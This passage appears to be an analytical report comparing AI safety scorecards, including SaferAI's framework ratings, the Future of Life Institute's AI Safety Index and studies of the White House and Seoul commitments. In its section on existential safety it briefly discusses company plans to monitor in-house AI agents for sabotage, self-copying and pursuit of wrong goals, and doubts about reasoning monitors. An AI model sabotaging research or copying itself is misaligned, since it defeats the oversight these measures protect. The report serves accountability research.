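Several companies had also made their standards depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another company had already developed the same dangerous capability without them, since its own model would then add little risk. This is close to what the race model predicts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company sets its standards by looking at the others, one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to lower theirs.

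The study's score for Anthropic applies to its May 2025 framework. Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. By July 2026, all five companies with July 2025 scores above had published fuller or updated frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute judged that these still had "weak teeth".

### Numerical thresholds at OpenAI and Amazon

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company's capability thresholds contain numbers. For full marks, a company needs at least one numerical threshold for every type of risk. It can get partial credit for a measurable threshold, even if it has not chosen a number.

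OpenAI has a numerical threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. A system reaches it if, for several months, it makes an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's models, possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI scored 25% on the criterion, presumably because its other thresholds were less exact.

Amazon's thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and other weapons depend on whether a model gives people "material uplift", meaning significant extra help. Amazon refers to controlled trials that could measure this help by comparing the results of people with and without the model, but it does not say how big the difference must be to count as material. Amazon also scored 25%, because the thresholds are at least measurable.

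The equal scores are hard to defend if they are meant to help hold companies to their commitments. An outsider could in principle show that OpenAI had crossed its threshold, whereas Amazon could decide after seeing a trial's results whether the help was material. The scores may be equal partly because the scale is coarse, with no score between 25% and 50%.

Google DeepMind, which scored 10%, has made its framework less precise about what counts as a dangerous acceleration in AI progress. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the next version referred only to substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates".

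The criterion has little effect on a company's total. It makes up 45% of a group of criteria, which counts for 30% of a larger group, which counts for 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total:

0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.022

Raising OpenAI's score on this criterion from 25% to full marks would therefore add less than two percentage points to its total. The criterion on pausing counts for only slightly more, at 3.25% of the total. Anthropic earned half marks on it, so a zero would lower its total by 1.6 points. Because the total combines 65 criteria, a company can abandon a very important promise and keep nearly the same score.

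Google DeepMind's total score stayed at 20% after it revised its framework in September 2025, although the study lists five ways the new version was weaker. Either those changes had little effect on the score or improvements elsewhere offset them.

### How reliable are the scores?

Four researchers produced the study's ratings. One gave initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another did so for governance. The other two then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This process could catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often independent raters would agree, because the reviewers checked existing scores instead of rating the frameworks from scratch.

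The study includes reasons and quotations for each of its 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all. A reader who thinks Amazon's 25% for its thresholds is too high can see what SaferAI gave it credit for.

The published ratings are not fully consistent. OpenAI has the highest score for risk analysis and evaluation in the main results, with 28% to Meta's 27%, but Meta leads in the appendix, with 30% to OpenAI's 25%. The appendix also praises Meta for setting more clearly quantitative thresholds than other companies, yet gives it 0% on the criterion for numerical thresholds. It commends Google DeepMind for the number of named councils involved in its decisions, though the study reports elsewhere that the company had removed their names from its framework.

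Most of these discrepancies change a total by about a point. They are too small to explain the large gap between Cohere and Anthropic or OpenAI, but Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind and xAI's fall from 18% to 16% may not reflect real differences.

### Combining the best existing practices

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it matched the best performer on every criterion, almost three times the median of 18%. A company could therefore raise its score a lot by copying promises others had already made.

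On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than the leading AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). NVIDIA, for example, did best on risk culture, partly because it promised regular safety drills. But such promises may be easier to make for companies that are not building the most powerful models and are less likely to have to act on them.

| Dimension | Median | Matching the best on every criterion |
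|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The 28% for risk analysis and evaluation seems to be a mistake. It is the same as OpenAI's own score, although OpenAI was not the best on every criterion in that dimension. The appendix gives best-practice scores of 23% for setting the maximum acceptable risk and 48% for turning it into thresholds and rules. Applying the study's weights gives:

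(0.35 × 23) + (0.65 × 48) = 39.3

With 39% in place of 28%, the overall figure rises from 51% to about 54%.

The correction slightly weakens one of the study's explanations. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from banking or aviation but have not done so, whereas good methods of risk analysis for AI may not exist yet. Risk analysis and evaluation still has the lowest best-practice score, but that score is now 22 points above the median instead of 11, so companies have more to learn from one another in this area than the study implies.

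### A rating of documents

The main objection to SaferAI's ratings is that a company can write a good framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues accept this and give the example of xAI, which had promised in its framework to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

A company may also take precautions that it leaves out of its framework. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, largely because it had made many of its commitments optional. On AI Lab Watch, which also counted research and test reports, Google DeepMind had scored about four times as high as Meta.

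The criteria mostly assess whether a procedure exists rather than whether it is good, so even a company that follows its framework exactly may not be safe. A company could earn marks for a clear capability threshold set so high that a dangerous model could fall below it, or for hiring outside auditors who know too little to find problems.

A related objection is that specific promises are easier to fault than vague ones. If a company promises to stop at a certain test score, anyone who sees the score can check, but nobody can prove that a company failed to act "as appropriate". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, which xAI published the month after releasing Grok 4, no longer contained them.

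A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic weakened its framework's requirements for protecting such a model from insiders working for a foreign state. Outsiders could see the change only because the original wording was precise. A company that had promised "appropriate security" could have made the same decision without changing its framework's text.

This objection applies more strongly to counting broken promises than to SaferAI's method, because SaferAI gives companies credit for being specific. But the credit is small. A company that replaces a number with a vague phrase may lose a point or two in SaferAI's rating, while keeping the number exposes it to bad publicity and, in California, to fines for violating its own framework.

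SaferAI answers that a framework is meant to create this exposure. It chose practices that it thinks companies should make public, so that employees, governments and customers can judge them before anything goes wrong. On this view, a company with excellent but secret precautions deserves a low score, because nobody outside the company can rely on them.

A low score from SaferAI shows that a company has given outsiders little to hold it to, but a high score shows only that the company has made detailed promises, and someone still has to check whether it keeps them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported a persistent gap between companies' frameworks and their practices. SaferAI had also found most of the failings the institute listed, such as missing independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds, in the frameworks themselves.

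Neither kind of score reveals much about the balance between safety and capability research. None of the 65 criteria measures the share of a company's staff, computing power or money that goes to safety. The closest criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, and nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on it. Anthropic scored 75%, partly because its officer's duties included making sure that the policy had enough resources, but the company did not have to say how much that was.

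### Do practices from nuclear power and aviation suit AI?

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation can estimate the chance of an accident partly because they have decades of experience with similar machines. AI companies are trying to prevent disasters that have never happened, and their models may have abilities they don't expect. A company that stated a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe might score higher in SaferAI's ratings than one that admitted it did not know, even if the 1% was little more than a guess.

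Rigid rules could also do harm if they turn out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's essay on Anthropic's 2026 framework for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. For instance, if crossing a threshold automatically triggers an expensive pause, staff have a reason to conclude that the model is just below the threshold.

SaferAI concedes that its criteria are an aspirational benchmark, not a description of what companies can achieve today, and that AI may need methods nobody has invented. But it argues that the lack of experience makes it more important to decide on safeguards in advance. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, and an AI company may not be able to learn from a disaster that is global or irreversible.

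The objection also applies much more to some criteria than to others. A company can set up an internal audit, or a board committee that can overrule the chief executive, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit.

Five criteria explicitly require numbers for the maximum acceptable risk and for the capability and safeguard thresholds. Together they make up about 9% of the total score. Removing them and scaling up the rest would raise Anthropic's score from 34% to only about 36%, so demands for unrealistic precision are not the main reason companies score badly.

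## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index, a broader scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, also uses SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks in one of its six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, particularly AI. The index also covers test results, published research, whistleblower rules, lobbying and military contracts. The first edition came out in late 2024. The fourth, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators.

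### Choosing companies and collecting evidence

The institute chose companies mainly by the capability of their models, as ranked on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and by whether they were still investing in advanced AI. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The French company Mistral, added in this edition, is the only European one. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing.

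| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, testing by outsiders, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on four sets of safety tests, protection against tampering, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Identifying, analysing and treating risks, and deciding who is responsible for them |
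| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models used in-house, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblower protection |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models' behaviour, voluntary commitments, incident reports, public warnings, lobbying |

Of the index's domains, current harms focuses most on outcomes, such as how models behave in tests. Information sharing focuses on them least, since five of its ten indicators record whether a company has signed or submitted something.

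Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also summarised the relevant Chinese law for each domain. American companies often make voluntary safety promises, while Chinese companies may respond more to regulation, including draft rules. Counting only promises could therefore be unfair to the Chinese companies.

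### What the companies told the institute

On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public evidence. The institute says the survey had 35 questions, but the counts in the published headings add up to 34: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on the use of new models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

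Some answers described practices that outsiders would struggle to observe. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished their safety tests only after the company had made the model widely available to its own staff. This matters because a model that can sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere could do so before the public uses it. OpenAI also said testers could publish freely about a model after its release, but needed the company's approval to publish what they had found beforehand.

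Z.ai answered that it had not commissioned independent tests of its model for dangerous capabilities before release. It reported several safeguards for in-house use, including keeping records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

### From letters to scores

Seven reviewers graded the companies. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

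Each reviewer reads all the evidence in a domain and gives each company a single letter grade for that domain. The institute describes what each grade means but does not set weights for the indicators. In existential safety, for example, one reviewer could base the grade mainly on a company's research and another mainly on its plans.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use:

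| A | A− | B+ | B | B− | C+ | C | C− | D+ | D | D− | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C in one domain, its score for that domain would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.43.

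The published results are consistent with giving each company the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. A score of 2.43 is a C+ because it is above 2.3 but below 2.7. Under that rule, OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C, although the report's text calls it a C+ in one place.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
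|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
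| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Averaging the values of Anthropic's six letter grades gives 2.55, not 2.66, because each letter leaves out any amount by which the company's score exceeded the minimum for that grade. These omitted fractions also explain how the institute can say that OpenAI leads in risk assessment when three companies have a C+.

If the institute rounded each score to the nearest letter grade instead, six of the nine overall grades would rise. Anthropic would get a B−, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D−. Only Mistral would still fail. A key finding of the institute is that bad safety practices are a global problem, because an American, a Chinese and a European company all failed. The scores support this finding much better than the letters do, since 0.65 is very low whether or not it counts as an F.

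### How firm is the ranking?

The top four places are fairly secure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay in the same order if any one of the six domains is removed, whatever exact scores their letter grades represent.

The next three places are not. A reader might want to leave out current harms, for instance, because it relies heavily on safety tests and Ren and colleagues found that scores on many such tests rise with a model's general capability. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to 5.28. Its C− for current harms represents a score between 1.7 and 2.0, so the average of the other five domains is between these two values:

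(5.28 − 2.0) ÷ 5 = 0.66

(5.28 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI. The three ranges overlap, so the published letters can't show which company would be ahead. xAI's seventh place therefore depends on its F for current harms, which reviewers linked to reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children. That grade may be a good reason to rank xAI below the others, but it is largely unrelated to how much effort each company puts into safety research.

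A single reviewer can also change a close result. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company's grade in it by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.024. That is more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+ and the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The effect would be larger if fewer reviewers graded the domain.

An average score can hide a serious concern. Anthropic came first in the index, even though reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called this the contradiction at the heart of the index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system.

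Military use is one of nine indicators in one of the index's six domains. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, changing a company's military use grade from an A to an F would lower its overall score by only 0.07. An overall grade is therefore a poor measure of whether a company has done something unacceptable.

### Existential safety

The existential safety domain comes closest to the balance between safety and capability research. It has four indicators:

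- Existential safety strategy: whether the company has published a credible, detailed plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including when it would halt development and how it would stop anyone from using such AI to seize power.
- Internal monitoring and control: whether the company watches for misbehaviour in models that its own staff use, or has concrete plans to start once models reach a certain capability. Research on monitoring does not count unless the company says it will use it.
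- Technical AI safety research: how much the company has published that could help prevent large-scale harm. The institute extended the list of papers from AI Lab Watch, which leaves out capability research and work on models making things up.
- Supporting external safety research: whether the company gives outside researchers mentors, money or unusually deep access to its models.

The evidence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind shows how hard it is to tell what produced a grade.

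| Indicator | OpenAI (D+) | Google DeepMind (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | No explicit plan for controlling AGI; five general principles, including human control and several layers of defence | No explicit plan for controlling AGI; a detailed research agenda from its safety team |
| Internal monitoring | An AI model reviews the full records of standard in-house coding agents and alerts the company to suspicious actions | A promise to add safeguards if the company judges the risk of in-house use unacceptable |
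| Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | 28 | 40 |
| Outside research | $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, small credits for using its models, and mentors | A fund that reportedly pays out $5 million to $15 million a year, and mentors |

Google DeepMind had more publications and, if the figure for its fund is right, gave more money to outsiders. The institute took that figure from an outside website that lists grants, so it is weaker evidence than a company announcement. Google DeepMind also had the more detailed research agenda. To guard against a model that pursues the wrong goals, its safety team proposed training the model to behave well and building security measures that limit the damage if the training fails. Before release, the company would have to argue from evidence that the model could not cause severe harm or that its safeguards would catch any attempt.

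Yet Google DeepMind received the lower grade, most likely because OpenAI described a monitoring system already in use, while Google DeepMind described monitoring it might do. The institute also distinguishes between strategies adopted by a company's leaders and proposals by its researchers, which could have reduced the credit for the agenda. Or the two scores may have been almost equal but on opposite sides of the grade boundary at 1.3.

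The grades depend on whether reviewers think a company's research will work, as well as on how much it does. One reviewer rejected interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Others doubted that monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached a decision. These criticisms may be right, but a company could spend half its research budget on these two subjects and still get a low grade from such reviewers.

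The institute's grading scale is also open to interpretation. A D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans and little technical rigour. A C means a basic strategy with "general preparedness and research focus" but few technical or measurable safeguards. Google DeepMind's agenda and 40 publications seem closer to a C. But none of the nine companies had published a plan that quantified the chance of losing control of its AI, and a reviewer who considers this essential could reasonably give them all a D or worse.

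News coverage of the December 2025 edition focused on these low grades. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) reported that none of the eight companies had a credible plan to prevent catastrophic risks. Two of the six companies that received an F in this domain had still published some safety research, with nine publications on the list from Meta and four from Alibaba Cloud. The other four had none.

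These numbers are totals, not shares, and the survey answers about safety teams did not provide shares either. As on AI Lab Watch, a company can expand its capability research without losing credit for its safety research. Capability research can affect the grade only through the reviewers' judgement. The description of an F includes companies that increase the risk of a catastrophe, and several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. The reviewers may have marked the two companies down for this, but the published grades don't show by how much.

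### Changes since the first edition

The index covered six companies in its first edition, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute had seven reviewers for the first edition and has seven now. Robert Trager of Oxford is the only new reviewer since the previous edition.

The last two editions are also easier to compare because they share 35 indicators. The two new indicators, major incidents and military use, both fall under current harms. The table combines the July grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

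| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Existential safety, 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | D | D |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | F | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | F | F |
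| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | New | Not rated | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score dropped by only 0.03, so the lower grade is weak evidence of worse conduct. Meta's score improved, but it would have risen from sixth place to fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the scores of the companies that had been just ahead of it fell so far.

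The average score of the eight companies that appear in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai account for the whole decline, since the changes at the other five cancel out.

It is unclear how much of this decline reflects worse conduct. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek all received lower grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Conduct may have worsened in some areas. For example, risk assessment covers each company's current flagship model, which the company may have tested less thoroughly than its previous one. But DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D to F on very little evidence. The sheet describes it as a for-profit company and records no public whistleblower policy. Reviewers may have become stricter with companies that disclose almost nothing.

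OpenAI and xAI did not change their safety frameworks between the editions, so their grades in that domain provide a small test of the grading's consistency. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and its grade was C+ both times. xAI's framework dates from August 2025, but its grade fell from D+ to D. xAI's score may have dropped by only a few hundredths of a point, or reviewers may have expected more in 2026 than in 2025.

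Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B−, although the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also considered the framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, risk levels and reviews by outsiders. Each reviewer gives a single letter grade for a whole domain, so better documentation can outweigh the loss of an important promise.

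The institute aims to publish two editions a year, and released the previous winter edition on 2 December 2025. It has not yet released a winter 2026 edition, and its home page still lists the July edition as current.

### Can a campaign group grade fairly?

The Future of Life Institute both grades AI companies and campaigns on AI policy. Its recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", and the conclusion of its July index includes the panel's demand that companies honour their promises to pause. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy might reasonably doubt that it will get a fair grade.

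The information-sharing domain gives some grounds for this doubt, because it includes companies' positions on AI laws. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Someone who thought the law was badly designed could see that opposition as responsible.

The institute responds that it leaves the grading to a panel of reviewers, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It applied the same search rules to every company and published the evidence the reviewers received, so a company can look for mistakes and omissions.

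This deals with the risk that institute staff might adjust a grade to punish a company, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of selection, because the institute chose the indicators, wrote the descriptions of the grades and picked the panel. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Besides Revanur, David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI, and he called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Many experts on AI safety chose the field because they were worried, so a panel without such views might lack the necessary knowledge. A better remedy would be to include a few experts who are more sceptical of extreme risks and show whether their grades differ.

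### Credit for answering a survey and signing a letter

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are particularly easy to criticise. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

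The institute defends the first as a measure of openness. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its announcement of the previous edition, called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". The institute defends the second on the grounds that a public endorsement commits a company to restraint and puts safety ahead of competition.

The first defence is stronger because a company that answers detailed questions gives outsiders information they can check, no matter who asks the questions. Endorsing the letter is closer to agreeing with a policy. A company could spend heavily on safety research and still refuse to sign because it thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce.

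Neither indicator seems to have affected the grades much. Z.ai answered the survey and is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed the letter, but it received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. The three highest grades in the domain went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where several employees signed the letter but no leaders did.

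These two indicators also have little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of it. Going from an F to an A on both would add 0.13 points, which could separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud but couldn't change any of the top four places.

The survey's indirect effect is larger, because the answers also serve as evidence in other domains. A company that doesn't reply may lose credit for good practices it has never made public. This could be one reason xAI's governance grade fell from D to F. However, xAI had described its whistleblower protections in the previous survey, and the institute included some of those details again.

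### Confidential grades and unverified claims

The institute publishes average grades and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they might later need to work with. But readers can't tell from an average whether the reviewers agreed. For example, an A and an F average to a C, just as two Cs do.

The reviewers' comments suggest that they disagreed about how to treat missing information. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The 2020 survey had the same problem with projects that said nothing about safety, but put them in a separate category. The index has no such category, so a company with no evidence against it can receive the same F as one with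 a bad record.

The institute acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights makes consistent grading harder. It could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain anonymously, so that readers could see where the experts disagreed.

The published survey answers appear to contain at least one mix-up. A reply under OpenAI's name discusses last-minute changes to "3.1 Pro", which is a Google model, and the same text appears in Google DeepMind's column. If the reviewers received the same table, they had the wrong information about whether OpenAI releases the exact model it has tested.

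The institute cannot check most of what companies report about themselves. It says that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. For instance, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had fully implemented most of the measures in their safety frameworks. Meta had published the latest version of its framework on 7 April 2026, less than two weeks before the institute sent out the survey. Meta's report may be accurate, since a company can adopt a practice before writing it down, but the index contains no independent evidence for it.

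In some answers, companies disputed the institute's standards. The survey asked which forms of retaliation against whistleblowers each company's policy explicitly prohibited. OpenAI objected to the wording, saying that its policy forbids retaliation and that the law already defines this to include dismissal, demotion and pay cuts, so the policy need not list them. The legal effect may well be the same, but an explicit list is more useful to an employee deciding whether it is safe to speak up.

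Companies and reviewers also disagreed about what makes an outside tester independent. Google DeepMind pays its testers but said the payments were "in no way conditional on the conclusions they reach". OpenAI gives testers free use of its models and does not regard this as a financial incentive. Reviewers thought compensation from the two companies limited the testers' independence. A tester that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid conflict, although payment does not necessarily bias the result, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. OpenAI's list of testers included METR and the British and American governments' AI institutes, which had no financial ties to the company.

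Reviewers could better check companies' claims about whistleblowing because journalists and former employees had described what happened to people who spoke up. The reviewers concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. They found that Meta had a reasonable policy but was actively enforcing an agreement that prevented someone from criticising the company. Few outsiders can provide similar evidence about whether a company follows its safety framework.

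## Scores for keeping promises and for disclosure

Some groups of researchers compare AI companies' conduct with their promises, and others record how much the companies reveal about their models and practices. The two kinds of work overlap because outsiders can usually confirm that a company kept a promise only if it publishes the evidence.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

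The White House had not said what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met; leaks and press reports did not count.

The commitment to protect model weights from theft, for example, has three indicators. Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%:

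- Keeping the weights in a secure environment: yes. Anthropic described several protections, including controls that require two people.
- Detecting threats from insiders: yes. Its safety framework mentioned an insider-risk programme.
- Limiting access to staff who need it: no. The framework described tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

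Anthropic may well have restricted access. It lost the third point because of the wording of a document.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
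| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% |
| **All indicators** | **30** | **53%** | **83%** | **80%** |

OpenAI scored highest and Apple lowest, at 13%. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point because of its score on the commitment on society's greatest challenges, which covers teaching people about AI and research on problems such as climate change. Without that commitment's three indicators, Anthropic would have 24 points out of 27 (89%) and OpenAI 23 (85%).

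Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has 0% in the text and 100% in the table. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's three disputed points.

The 92% average for watermarking is misleading because half of the companies received all four points by default. Watermarks help people recognise images and sound made by AI, and these companies, which include Anthropic, had no models that produced either. The other eight companies averaged 84%.

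Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company, 480 scores in all, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest. About half of the final scores were a yes, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between guessing and perfect agreement, even though each question had only two possible answers. Wang and colleagues call it substantial. The main scorecards lack such a measure of reliability.

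Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. But those two indicators are together worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the gap has some other cause.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on them. A high score may also reflect steps that a company would have taken without the commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety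 organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the 30 indicators come close to measuring the balance between safety and capability research. One is whether a company advances AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 companies passed, and because scoring was yes-or-no, Apple and Salesforce got the same score as Anthropic. Adobe failed because the researchers did not count its work on fairness as safety research. The other is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Passing required evidence that the company gave these teams adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, and its separate pledge of 20% of its computing power was not among the commitments scored.

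### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises at the AI Seoul Summit, and the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others signed later. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy an AI system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

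The simplest way to track these promises is to list which companies have published a framework, as METR does in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, ten of the original 16 companies had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM and Mistral were among the six that had not.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test by checking whether each company had met every part of the promise. In an announcement carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it reported that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI.

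Meta and xAI therefore pass METR's test and fail the Midas Project's. Neither result is wrong, since xAI, for example, had published a document, though only a draft. But a company that publishes an inadequate document gets full credit under METR's rule, while the Midas Project's rule can group it with companies that have published nothing.

The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous system is much harder to track. It applies only when a company has a model whose risks it can't control, and the company usually makes that judgement itself. A list of published frameworks doesn't show whether the company kept this promise.

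### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main AI model. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The third edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

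| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six |

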